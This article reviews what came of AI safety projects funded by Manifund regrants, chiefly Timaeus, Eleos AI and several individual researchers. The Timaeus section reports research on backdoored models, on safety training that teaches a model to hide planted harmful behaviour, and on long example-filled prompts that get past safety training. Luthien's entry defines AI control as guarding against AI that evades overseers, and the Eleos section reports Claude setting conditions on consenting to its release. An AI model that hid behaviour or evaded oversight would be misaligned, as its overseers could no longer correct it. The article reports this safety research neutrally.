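# What became of the AI safety projects funded by Manifund regrants

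## How regrants work and what record they leave

Manifund is a small US charity that passes donors' money to other people's projects, many of them in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Austin Chen, who came from the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, founded it in 2023, and it has the equivalent of about two full-time staff, according to its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Part of its website works like a crowdfunding site, where anyone can post a proposal or donate. Manifund also runs a regranting program, in which a donor puts up money and either the donor or Manifund divides it among chosen individuals, called regrantors. Each regrantor decides alone which projects to fund. A grant from a regrantor's budget is called a regrant, and the person or organization that receives it is the grantee.

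Manifund took its regranting model from the FTX Future Fund, whose program, according to Manifund's launch post, gave out about $100 million in six months. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind that fund, collapsed in late 2022, and applicants to other funders then faced long waits for decisions. Manifund started its version in mid-2023 with about $2 million, $1.5 million of it from one anonymous donor. According to Manifund's review of that year, the donor chose five regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund chose eleven more, with about $50,000 each, and funded their budgets mainly with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grant process financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn.

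Manifund argues that specialists hear about promising people before foundations do, that one person can approve a grant faster than a committee, and that a lone regrantor will take risks a committee would decide against. It calls this approach "hits-based giving", meaning that a few very good grants are supposed to make up for many that achieve little. This makes the program hard to judge, because a long list of failures would not refute the approach and a short list of successes does not show how often grants succeed.

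### From proposal to payment

Most regrants start with a conversation between the regrantor and the person who needs the money. Sometimes the regrantor seeks out the applicant. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had asked the research group Forethought to apply before he gave it $200,000. In 2023 Joel Becker and Renan Araujo created a scholarship for people with ties to China, then put in $1,500 each for one scholar's study of a Chinese cybersecurity agency. Other regrantors pick proposals from Manifund's site.

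Each project needs a public page, where the applicant describes the work and sets a minimum sum and a deadline. Manifund pays only if pledges reach the minimum by the deadline. The regrantor pledges an amount and explains why, in anything from a few lines to a few pages. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and fits the charity's mission. They can veto it for any reason, though Manifund says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor. The grantee and Manifund then sign Manifund's *Grant Agreement*, which restricts the money to the stated project unless the charity approves a change in advance. The money goes to the grantee's account on the site, and the grantee withdraws it. In its announcement for 2025, Manifund said it can get from a regrantor's recommendation to a bank transfer in under a week.

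Few rules limit what regrantors can fund. They can support individuals, charities and sometimes companies, but not political campaigns. They can also invest instead of making grants. In 2023, Chen and another regrantor used their budgets to invest $40,000 in Lantern Bioworks, a company trying to prevent tooth decay with engineered bacteria. Regrantors can fund their own projects too, though Manifund examines these more strictly.

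This freedom weakens the evidence, because the person best placed to spot a grantee is often a friend, mentor or colleague. Adam Gleave, who gave $10,500 for introductory material on a mathematical theory of learning, had mentored the recipient and still worked with him. Rachel Weinberg, Manifund's engineer and Chen's wife, was one of the first regrantors, and a commenter on the launch post objected to her $50,000 budget. Chen replied that the two of them held budgets mainly to test their site by using it. Regrantors disclose such ties at least some of the time. Lauren Mangla, for example, noted beside a $50,000 regrant to Lightcone Infrastructure that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. So a regrantor's praise on a project page tends to be well informed but is often not independent.

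Regrantors also have limited time. The first ones were volunteers, and in September 2026 Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* still described about five hours a month as the ideal minimum. The large regrantors gave out much of their money in the last weeks of 2023, in such a rush that Manifund ran out of budget and turned down two recommendations it would normally have approved. Manifund conceded that it was unlikely the best opportunities had all turned up in December.

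### How much money, and in what sizes

On 6 July 2026, Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give* showed that 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects since the program began, totaling $5.1 million. Manifund's 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026, accounts for 146 of the grants and $2.0 million of the money. The totals have probably grown little since, because in September 2026 Manifund was still raising money for the next round of budgets. These sums are small for the field. Manifund estimates in its bulletin that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), gave about $409 million to it in 2025.

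A "grant" on the dashboard is one payment decision by one regrantor, so a single project can account for several. Forethought, for example, received $365,000 from five regrantors and counts as five grants. The 146 grants in the 2025 cycle went to about 88 projects, based on a count of the listed names. The number of grants also varies widely by regrantor. Three of the ten regrantors Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in that cycle's list of grants, while Ryan Kidd, who runs the training program MATS, appears dozens of times.

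The amounts run from $50 to $200,000, with a median of about $6,500. Seventeen grants were under $1,000, among them $600 toward presenting a poster at a conference in Tokyo and $502 for a researcher's trip from China to a conference on AI control. At the other end, ten grants of $50,000 or more hold about 43% of the money, and they went to only six projects:

- Forethought, which studies how society could get through the arrival of superintelligent AI
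- Lyptus Research, a new research group in Sydney
- Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong and a conference venue
- Apart Research, which trains and supports new researchers
- a feature film about humans gradually losing influence to AI
- a blogging fellowship at the magazine *Asterisk*

The concentration could be even greater in 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner alone gave $400,000 for computing and other costs of research mentored by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. He gave half at first and the other half after seeing two months of progress.

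In the discussion under the launch post, Chen estimated that $10,000 covers one or two months of a salary after tax. A median regrant therefore pays for a few weeks of someone's time, and it would be unfair to judge it a failure for not producing an institution. The success rate could also differ greatly depending on whether it is counted by grants or by dollars, because a few large grants would dominate the dollar figure but barely affect the other.

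The $5.1 million total includes some regrants that have nothing to do with AI safety, most of them small. The 2025 cycle includes small sums for a pilot experiment on reducing the need for sleep, a campaign against the culling of male chicks, and a project on organ donation, which received $5,000. The first year included work on pandemic prevention.

The sum on a project page is often larger than the regrants in it. Lightcone raised $238,000 on its page, of which $135,000 came from regrantors. Apart raised $135,000, with $115,000 from regrantors. The rest came from other donors on the site, some of whom give large amounts. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is not part of the regranting program, gave $1.75 million through its own Manifund account in 2025. Manifund counted about $5.9 million in donations of all kinds that year and $7.05 million in the first ten months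 of 2026, so a project "funded on Manifund" may never have received a regrant.

### The project page as evidence

Most of what outsiders can learn about a regrant is on its project page. It opens with the proposal, in which the applicant describes the planned work, who will do it, and how much it will cost. Donations appear as they come in, usually with the regrantor's reasons, and anyone can comment. The grantee may later post updates and a final report. A status label shows how far along the project is.

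Few funders publish as much about their decisions as Manifund. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported 327 grants paid over the period and noted that 52 grantees, with grants worth $1.41 million, had asked for no public report. Manifund usually sends applicants who ask for this to another funder. Its public list therefore covers nearly everything regrantors funded, but underrepresents work that has to stay private. Manifund makes some exceptions, letting grantees sign their agreement elsewhere to keep their names off the site.

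The record contains less about a project after the grant is paid. In its review of 2023, Manifund admitted that, as far as it could tell, grantees and grantmakers interacted little after a grant was made, and that it offered no further support itself. A grant page can therefore contain a careful argument for the grant but nothing about the results. The lack of an update is only weak evidence that a project failed. For example, Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher with a 2023 regrant, sent monthly updates directly to Marcus Abramovitch, one of his funders, but the grant page didn't show how often they were in touch.

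Pages also close before some of the most important results appear. Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, received $7,200 from Becker in October 2023 to spend five weeks on research instead of job applications. He founded Eleos AI about a year later, too late to be included in a report written at the end of the five weeks.

Information about what happened afterwards has to come from other sources: published papers, other funders' grant lists, employers' websites, and very often Manifund and its grantees. The fullest account of the program's successes, Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, is a request for donations. It argues that a handful of big wins is enough to show the program's worth, since a few successes are expected to justify the spending on everything else. Manifund chose those wins with the help of a ranking it had asked an AI model to make. The argument holds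 for the program as a whole if one grant did enough good to justify everything spent, as Manifund claims for its 2023 regrants to the research group Timaeus, but it doesn't show what became of the other two hundred projects.

### What counts as an outcome

"It worked" can mean several things when said of a regrant, and they come apart easily.

| Outcome | Meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the plan | The grantee did what the proposal promised, at roughly the promised scale | The proposal next to the final report |
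| Output | The project produced something that others can inspect, such as a paper, dataset, tool, article or course | The thing itself |
| Uptake | People outside the project used an output | Citations, users, adoption by a company or government |
| Follow-on funding | Other funders gave money after the regrant, whether or not because of it | Those funders' grant lists |
| Career move | The grantee went on to a new job, course of study or organization in the field | Employers' pages, the grantee's own account |
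| Stalled | The project ended or stopped reporting without its planned output or a stated successor | The page, then a search beyond it |
| Unreported | The project page has no account of results | The page alone |

"Unreported" describes a project's Manifund page, so an unreported project has not necessarily stalled. A grantee might publish a good paper and forget to mention it on Manifund. A project can also stall and still have an up-to-date page, if the grantee files an honest final report saying that the work failed.

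Follow-on funding is the easiest of these to measure in dollars and probably the easiest to read too much into, because funders watch one another. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* presents this as an advantage. Its example is Gavin Leech's review of AI safety research in 2024, which began with an $8,000 regrant from Nanda. Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and by Manifund's account, that mention led Coefficient Giving to pay for the rest. A later grant like this shows that the regrant attracted attention, but judging the quality of the work requires looking at the output.

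Nearly half of all regrants date from April 2025 or later, which also limits what can be concluded about their results. A project can produce outputs within months, but their uptake and the project's effects on careers take years to show, so the 2023 grants are a much better test of both.

The measures can diverge widely, as in this invented case. A regrantor gives Maya, a physics graduate, $15,000 for four months' work on a tool to detect when a language model recognizes that it is being tested. In the second month, another group releases a better tool. Maya drops hers, spends the remaining time checking the other group's results, and posts her findings on a personal blog with very few readers. One of them works at an AI company and hires her. She never updates her project page.

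Maya's project stalled, since she never delivered the tool she had planned and named nothing as its successor. Her page has no report. She did produce an output, but almost no one used it, and she received no follow-on funding. She also made a career move that Manifund could fairly list among its successes, so a donor who wanted another trained researcher in the field may have got a bargain for the $15,000, even without the tool.

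## New research organizations: Timaeus and its successors

The clearest sign that a regrant to a new organization went well is that regrantors funded it first and larger funders later gave it more. Manifund's favorite example is Timaeus, a research group that started with about $143,000 from regrantors in 2023. Three years later it merged into Resolution, which has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Timaeus also put enough of its plans in writing for readers to compare its research with what it promised.

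### What Timaeus set out to study

A neural network's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training adjusts them little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's errors. Most interpretability research, which studies the insides of neural networks, examines networks that have already been trained. Developmental interpretability studies the training itself, to find out when and how structures form inside a network. The founders of Timaeus suspected that much of this happens in sudden changes, which they called phase transitions, the physics term for changes like water freezing. A researcher who could detect these transitions would know when to look inside a network, and perhaps where.

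Their tools came from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights produce the same behavior. The theory's learning coefficient is low when there is a lot of room to change the weights without changing the behavior, and high when even small changes matter. Timaeus uses it to measure how complex a solution the network has found.

The theory also predicts which solution a learner will settle on. Every candidate has a score called its free energy, and the lowest score wins. Leaving out smaller terms, the score is

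F ≈ nL + λ log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the loss per example and λ is the learning coefficient. Suppose a crude solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 2, while a precise one has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 10. With 1,000 examples, the crude solution scores about 114 and the precise one about 159, so the crude one wins. With 10,000 examples the scores are about 1,018 and 992, and the precise one wins. The switch comes at around 7,100 examples, and it is abrupt: the learner drops one solution for another.

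That formula describes an idealized learner that considers every possible setting of its weights at once. Training changes a real network's weights in small steps, so it was unclear whether real networks would make the same jumps, and whether anyone could detect those jumps in a network of useful size.

In their 2023 proposal on Manifund, Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Stan van Wingerden and the mathematician Daniel Murfet asked for six months' funding to find out whether the approach was viable. They promised to:

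- finish an analysis of phase transitions in the "toy model of superposition", a tiny network that represents more features than it has dimensions
- do the same for induction heads, the parts of a language model that recognize and continue repeated patterns
- look for transitions in other networks whose inner structure researchers already knew, and sort the weights at each transition into those that drive the change and those that respond to it
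- assess, confidentially, whether the research could speed up the development of more capable AI

The team planned to write papers for conferences or journals. In the proposal, they also predicted concrete new techniques for AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) within two years. If the project succeeded, they expected developmental interpretability to become one of the main branches of alignment research within a few years.

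### The money, from $143,000 to $160 million

Earlier in 2023 the team had run a conference on singular learning theory and alignment, with about 40 people attending in person and 140 online, but they had no research funding. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson 2025), a review written for Manifund, puts the regrants at $143,200 from Evan Hubinger, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Ryan Kidd. Hubinger, an alignment researcher, gave the most. Manifund dates the regrants to August 2023. The payments on Hoogland's account total $144,650, so small donors apparently supplied the difference.

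Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, Kidd's training program. According to Manifund, Weinberg and Kidd added their money because of Hubinger's grant and endorsement. The support of the four regrantors is therefore closer to one well-informed opinion with some backing than to four separate opinions, though Richardson treats their number as a point in the grant's favor because several experts had judged the project worth funding.

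Timaeus announced itself as an organization in October 2023, then received a larger grant that autumn from funders the team had applied to before the regrants. A table published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists $426,000 for Timaeus from SFF's own process and $29,400 through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel program whose largest funder was also Tallinn. The total of $455,400 matches the $455,000 in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026). Richardson's figure of $500,000 appears to be rounded up. The table also lists grants for related work, with $20,000 for the organizers of the conference and $50,900 for "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", presumably the work of Liam Carroll, who later joined Timaeus.

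When Timaeus returned to Manifund in 2024 with a much bigger request, it had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff. Its proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, reported $800,000 in funding since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, enough to last until January 2025. It asked for another $670,000 to cover eight months of work. Timaeus received $80,680, enough for about one month at the planned rate of spending. Nearly all of it came from two donations of $50,000 and $30,000.

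The funding gap closed in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totaling $1,557,000, made on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy lists the same sum as a single entry. Manifund, however, says Coefficient Giving made two grants to Timaeus in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. The $1.5 million could be the Good Ventures total, rounded, in which case the $2 million was a further grant later in the year. Alternatively, Manifund may mean the same two grants and have the amounts wrong. Timaeus therefore got either about $1.6 million or about $3.6 million from this funder before the merger, but the funder's own records support only the lower figure.

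The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also supported Timaeus again in 2025, on less generous terms. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $276,000 for Timaeus, but $206,000 of that was a matching pledge, which Timaeus could collect only by raising money from other donors. The remaining $70,000 was unconditional. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, also funded some of Timaeus's research.

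In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into a new nonprofit with researchers from AISI's alignment team. The nonprofit launched as Sequent and soon changed its name to Resolution. Its launch post lists seven founders. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, where Irving was chief scientist. Before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, Resolution wants to develop reasons to be confident that it will be safe. It aims to do this by running several lines of theory and experiment in parallel and automating as much of the research as possible. It plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The heads of its research areas will choose their own directions and report to Irving.

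According to Resolution, Coefficient Giving committed $108 million of the $160 million maximum as a base, and the rest depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. The two sides went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now. Resolution, which now includes a former grantee of the regranting program, has a small part of the base to regrant to alignment researchers elsewhere and to infrastructure the field shares.

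It is hard to say how much of this grant is follow-on funding for Timaeus. Manifund credits Timaeus with a fifth of it when calculating that its regrants earned a 53-fold return, but Manifund chose that share itself. Coefficient Giving's announcement, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), confirms that the grant is the funder's largest for AI safety, but describes the recipient as "a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving" and does not mention Timaeus. Timing also mattered, since nobody in the field was making grants this large in 2024, when Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and recently recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, two groups much older than Resolution.

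The earlier grants are therefore the better measure of what funders thought of Timaeus. Within months of the regrants, SFF and Lightspeed recommended about three times as much money, and Open Philanthropy's $1.6 million was about eleven times the regrants. All of this money went to Timaeus for its own research, and the people who chose to fund it had no stake in Manifund's record. Timaeus easily passes the test of first funding followed by larger funding, even without Resolution.

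### What came of the 2023 promises

Timaeus and its collaborators wrote papers completing the first two items on their list. The first, by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues in 2023, examined the toy model of superposition and compared the jumps that the theory predicts for an idealized learner with those that occur in training. Timaeus concluded from this paper and work on another simple kind of network that phase transitions are real and that its methods can detect them. The team had already presented preliminary results at its conference before the regrants, so the regrants account for only part of this progress.

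The second paper, by Hoogland and colleagues in 2024, studied how larger and more realistic models learn to pick up a pattern from examples in their input, an ability known as in-context learning. According to Timaeus, these models went through distinct stages, which could be seen in the learning coefficient, but without the same sharp transitions as the small models. In some stages the loss barely changed while the coefficient fell substantially, which Timaeus reads as a sign that the model had changed how it computed its answers.

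This is probably the project's most useful finding, because it suggests that the coefficient can reveal something the standard measure doesn't. It also weakens the idea the project started from. In their 2023 Manifund proposal, the team wrote that they had theoretical and empirical reasons to believe phase transitions dominate training. A year later they described gradual stages in the models that matter most, and argued that the same theory covered those too. That could be true, but it is a looser claim and harder to refute. Richardson didn't mention this change when he wrote that the key insight about phase transitions seemed to have been validated.

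The third item remained unfinished. Hoogland wrote in the project's final report that the team still planned to sort the weights into those that drive a transition and those that respond, over the following months. The team had done some of the planned analysis of structure inside the networks, and more was under way. The report does not mention the assessment of whether the research might speed up AI capabilities. The results were supposed to be confidential, but Hoogland could easily have said whether the assessment had been done.

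Hoogland called the project "a major success". That is fair by the project's own goal, which was to decide whether the approach deserved more work, and two papers on schedule are a good result for a grant of this size. But SFF's money arrived only a few months after the regrants, so the second paper can't be credited to Manifund's funding alone. The judgment that the approach is viable also comes from the people who proposed it and would run the organization built on it.

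Outside assessments of the research have been limited, given the amount of money involved. Richardson described his own understanding of the field as shallow. Adam Gleave, commenting on the 2024 proposal, praised the team and its output but said he had not evaluated the research in depth and that others should not defer to him on it. He was also wary of the approach, because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. Gleave had ties to Timaeus, since he advised its staff about once a month and Hoogland worked from office space run by Gleave's organization. As a sign that the ideas had spread, Gleave pointed to the interpretability team at EleutherAI, an open research group with no part in the grant, which had begun its own studies of how networks develop during training.

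### The 2024 plan, with an eighth of the money

In its second proposal, Timaeus planned to move from showing that the method worked to using it on safety problems. It wanted to apply restricted versions of the learning coefficient, which measure only one part of a network or its behavior on only one kind of data. It had used the coefficient mostly on models with millions of weights and planned to scale up to models with billions. In August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped, Hoogland posted a final report covering each of the four projects.

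| What Timaeus planned | What Hoogland reported |
|---|---|
| A safety test based on what happens inside a model, not only on its behavior | Grew into a project called "singular psychometrics", which Timaeus never published. Some of the ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a paper funded by AISI |
| A way to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave | Timaeus built no detector. Someone else independently completed a similar project with a closely related method, and it worked |
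| An explanation of why safety training can hide deceptive behavior instead of removing it | A position paper, *You Are What You Eat*. The applied work continues in *Patterning*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 |
| A study of how very long prompts full of examples can get past a model's safety training | Not done. A later paper, *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, covers related questions |

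None of the four projects turned out as planned. Hoogland gave two believable reasons, a funding shortfall and the usual changes in research priorities. With an eighth of its budget, the team could hardly have finished all four. By early 2025 it had decided to go straight to the safety test, the last and most ambitious item on the list.

That test was meant to distinguish between two models with the same benchmark score, one that had memorized the answers and one that could do the task. In a progress update, Timaeus reported that it had solved the engineering problems of measuring the learning coefficient in models with billions of parameters, and that it expected to finish by the end of March 2025. This was an advance on the 2024 proposal, in which the limit was a few hundred million parameters. The planned publication never appeared. Other researchers had independently reached some of the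 main ideas, including item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Hoogland wrote that this made the project less valuable.

For the backdoor project, Timaeus had reasoned that a model with a hidden trigger might compute its answers differently when its inputs shifted slightly, and that a coefficient restricted to certain data would detect this. The outside project used the Bayesian influence function, which Hoogland describes as a closely related tool. If its results hold up, the general idea was right, although Timaeus did not demonstrate it itself.

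The work on deceptive behavior has lasted the longest. It began with a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger (the main donor behind the first grant) and his colleagues planted a harmful behavior in a language model and then tried to train it away. The model learned to hide the behavior more precisely. They suspected that training tends to produce the simplest change that removes the visible problem, and adding a narrower trigger can be simpler than giving up the behavior. The formula for free energy describes this kind of trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, which gave Timaeus a way to study the problem. According to Hoogland, *Patterning* extends the work toward correcting biases in reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. It comes closest to the alignment techniques that the founders had forecast for 2025, and it arrived about a year late.

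The 2024 proposal also described a fifth project, on how easily someone can undo a model's safety training. It was joint work with the Gradient Institute, a research nonprofit in Sydney that was paying part of the cost, and the two organizations planned to submit a paper in early 2025. Hoogland's report covers only the other "four proposed projects."

Compared with the plan, the report shows that Timaeus dropped one project, other people completed a second, a third lacks its main publication and a fourth took a different form. That is a poor record of delivery, but Timaeus grew throughout the period and found new funders. Coefficient Giving and AISI were paying for a team and a line of research, and had no obligation to care whether Timaeus finished a partly funded list of projects from 2024. Hoogland's report is candid about all this and, though more than a year late, is more useful than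 a project page with no final report.

### Luthien, Coordinal Research and Lyptus Research

Regrantors have since paid for other young organizations, and three of them show how early most of this record still is.

Luthien received $20,000 from Kidd in April 2025. Jai Dhyani, a former machine-learning engineer at Meta and a MATS alumnus, founded it to bring AI control into everyday use. AI control is a set of methods for keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to evade its overseers. Redwood Research had developed the approach, and Dhyani argued in *Luthien* for testing it in real deployments as soon as possible. He was seeking $500,000 and was the only person on the team.

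Luthien raised $170,470 in all on Manifund, about a third of the goal, according to the site's payment record. Most of it was a single $125,000 donation from a donor not named in the record. Scott Wofford joined as co-founder. In early 2026 Luthien (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The founders said that grants moved too slowly for the market they wanted to influence, and that Seldon Lab, the January-to-April startup program they had joined, required a for-profit company. They also said they had contacted every donor about the remaining grant money and settled each case individually.

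Within months Dhyani was working on Separatrix, which studies how people and AI systems might come to trust each other, for example through safety tests that don't deceive the model. In its Manifund proposal, *Creating conditions for cooperative strategies to dominate adversarial ones among near-future AIs*, he calls Luthien his previous project and refers to a "post-mortem" of it. Separatrix started with two full-time staff, Dhyani and his partner, Crystal Stellwagen, and about $30,000 left over from Luthien. According to Manifund's record, it has since raised $205,075, more than Luthien raised there in total.

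Luthien's outcome is hard to classify. Dhyani says it produced a free, open-source platform for AI control, and it has a stated successor, so it did not stall in the sense used here. It is unclear whether the company still exists without him. There was follow-on funding, but most of it went to a different idea. Separatrix published its first quarterly report at the end of August 2026, and Dhyani admitted that logistics had taken up much of the first two months. It is too early to assess its research.

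Coordinal Research received $15,000 in April 2025, $10,000 from Kidd and $5,000 from Austin Chen. Its Manifund listing describes its aim as speeding up research on deploying AI systems safely. By Chen's estimate, $15,000 pays one person for about two or three months. The dashboard records payments but not results, so it doesn't show whether Coordinal succeeded or whether the grant helped its founders find their next funder.

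Lyptus Research is the newest of the three and received by far the most. In April 2026 Joel Becker gave the Sydney group grants of $100,000 and $50,000, which is all the money it raised on its Manifund page. Becker wrote on Manifund that his earlier praise of "Sean", apparently the group's leader, had held up well, and that colleagues' views had strongly influenced his current opinion. He therefore based the grants on personal knowledge gained over some time, as Hubinger did with Timaeus. Lyptus asked for the money as bridge funding until a larger grant comes through, and six months is not long enough to tell whether one will. Timaeus received its first larger grant after only a few months but took about a year and a half to reach its first million.

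## Individual researchers: what the grant bought and where they went next

Most regrants pay one person for a few weeks or months of work and don't lead to a new organization. These grants can have a research outcome (what the project found or built) and a career outcome (whether the person then took a job, began a doctorate, started an organization, or left the field). One outcome can be good while the other is bad. In the invented case of Maya, her tool project failed, but she found a job. Another researcher might publish a useful paper but leave AI safety because they can't find a job in the field.

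Regrantors often consider both the work a grant pays for and what the researcher will do next. When Evan Hubinger backed the independent researcher Lawrence Chan in 2023, he wrote on Manifund that alignment research without a mentor doesn't have a great record. He thought the project might do little more than keep Chan learning and working, but he counted that as a benefit too.

### Robert Long and Eleos AI

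Robert Long, the AI consciousness researcher, had the best-known career outcome in the program, following a grant of about the median size. By 2023 he had a PhD in philosophy from New York University, had led a research group on digital minds at the Future of Humanity Institute, and had just finished a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. In *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, he asked for up to $12,000 to cover five weeks' salary so that he could write a strategy document for the field and spend more time on experiments. Without the money, he would have spent that time talking to journalists and applying for jobs and funding.

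Joel Becker had shared a house with Long for a couple of months that year. Long had told him there was a worrying chance of conscious AI within years, and had described experiments he could run only with access to the most advanced models. Long had contacts at the companies that make these models, but he wasn't sure whether to bother them with a request. Becker found this hesitation absurd. He thought Long should be considering whether to start a research group as soon as possible.

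Becker based the size of the grant on Long's schedule. Long was writing one paper with Ethan Perez of Anthropic and another with Jeff Sebo, and he spent the rest of his time, about 20 hours a week, on media requests and looking for work. Becker wanted to pay him to spend those hours on experimental research instead. Five weeks came to 100 hours, which Becker rounded up to 120 and paid at $60 an hour, or $7,200. He admitted that Long didn't really need the money, that a grant could change only part of what Long did, and that the subject was far beyond his own expertise.

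Five smaller donations brought the total to $12,020. According to Manifund's record, Long withdrew $10,000 and left the rest in his account, which fits Becker's view that Long wasn't short of money.

Long posted his update more than a year later and called the grant "absolutely clutch". He had done more of the work Becker wanted and finished the paper with Perez, on whether an AI system's statements about itself could help show if it matters morally. He said the paper had grown into a small research program, and gave as an example a study he and Perez co-authored (Binder, Chua et al., 2024). The study was about whether language models can introspect, meaning learn about themselves from their internal states and not from their training data. According to the paper's title, they can. If so, researchers might be able to ask a model about its beliefs and goals instead of painstakingly analyzing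 its workings.

This is a good research outcome for 120 hours, but the grant was only partly responsible. Becker had listed the Perez paper among Long's existing commitments, and the Center for AI Safety's *Robert Long*, a biography from his fellowship, already mentions a paper on introspection and self-report in language models. The grant probably helped him finish sooner. Long's update doesn't mention the strategy document.

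About a year after the grant, Long founded Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing and what people would owe them if they did. According to Manifund, Eleos has raised more than $2 million, nearly 280 times Becker's grant, from funders including Macroscopic and Longview. Manifund doesn't say how much each funder gave.

Eleos had some influence almost immediately. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Long and nine co-authors, warned that people could mistakenly harm AI systems that matter morally or look after systems that don't. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had hired co-author Kyle Fish to work on AI welfare full-time.

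In spring 2025, Eleos assessed Claude Opus 4 before its release. Eleos interviewed the model at length about its welfare and moral status, whether it agreed to be released, and how it would like people to treat it. The team ran the first interviews on an unfinished version and then checked the findings on the final one. Anthropic published the results, including a summary written by Eleos, in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks.

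In these interviews Claude readily used the language of experience, such as calling itself satisfied, but it kept adding that it didn't know whether this was real consciousness. When the interviewers asked it to consent to being released, it often set conditions. If they had brought up AI welfare, it asked for welfare tests, continuous monitoring, a way to opt out and independent representation. With a more general prompt, it asked for safety guarantees, better accuracy and openness with users. It rated its own welfare, if it had any, as positive. It expected its welfare to suffer from harmful requests, pressure to be dishonest, repetitive work of little value and failing to help users.

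Eleos also found that the model's answers changed dramatically with the conversation, which weakens the rest of the evidence from the interviews. Simple changes in the prompt could lead the model to claim that it was a person and that others were wrong to deny it, or to dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. Eleos was uncertain whether a model can truly report on its internal states. It considered the interviews limited evidence, but worth having partly because they set a precedent and partly because consistent, unprompted expressions of distress would be a reason for concern.

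Anthropic was just as cautious about its own tests of the model's choices. In one, the model chose between pairs of tasks, and its choices ranked 87.2% of the harmful ones below doing nothing. Anthropic said it was not confident that this or the interviews revealed anything meaningful about Claude's welfare, because it had trained the model to be helpful rather than to report accurately on its internal states. When NYU (2025) announced a public discussion of the results with Fish and Long, it noted that both teams had warned against taking the evidence at face value.

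Manifund describes this as the first officially commissioned welfare evaluation of a frontier model. The system card doesn't make that claim, but it does call Anthropic's wider investigation a pilot. The better sign that Eleos was useful is that it did a second assessment, of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Eleos AI Research*, a set of notes on a later system card, describes that assessment and reports that the model was significantly less suggestible about its welfare than Opus 4.

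Eleos has also moved toward the experiments that Becker wanted from Long in 2023. Its chief scientist, Dillon Plunkett, leads its empirical research, according to MATS, and Eleos's Patrick Butlin has advertised for junior researchers to run experiments on current AI systems. Becker was right about Long's potential, but it is harder to say how much he helped Long realize it, because Long's update credits the grant with research and doesn't mention Eleos. Becker's advice to think about a research group may have mattered more than his $7,200.

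### Technical projects that changed course

Most individual regrants had no such follow-up. Four people with projects on the inner workings of neural networks had more typical results, and at least three of them ended up doing something other than what they had planned.

Lovis Heindrich received $11,000 from Neel Nanda in 2024 to study sparse autoencoders, which split the activity inside a neural network into many separate features, in the hope that each one stands for a single concept. Researchers usually guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it, but this can mislead them. Heindrich planned instead to trace the circuits behind the features, which are the earlier parts of the network that switch them on. He wrote in his proposal that if the project failed, the most likely reasons would be that the circuits were spread too widely or relied on features that nobody could interpret.

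He looked at features related to cybersecurity, bias, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether a question can be answered. The circuits were highly distributed in all four areas, as he had feared, and a feature that worked on some examples often failed on others from the same area. So he stopped studying the circuits and asked whether the features represented general ideas at all.

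He took features that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in one dataset and tested them on four others. He compared them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the network's activity. Some features did better than the probes on particular pairs of datasets, and others barely beat chance. None was reliably better than the probes across all the new data. An ICML workshop accepted the resulting paper in 2025.

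Heindrich therefore didn't deliver what he had planned, but he did produce a useful negative result about a method that Nanda, in his reasons for the grant, had called one of the most promising in the field. The project was also cheap. An Oxford research group paid for computing and travel, so the whole $11,000 went on salary for three months of full-time work and five of part-time work. Nanda, who had mentored Heindrich at MATS, had warned that the project might well lead nowhere interesting. Heindrich's final report doesn't say where he went next.

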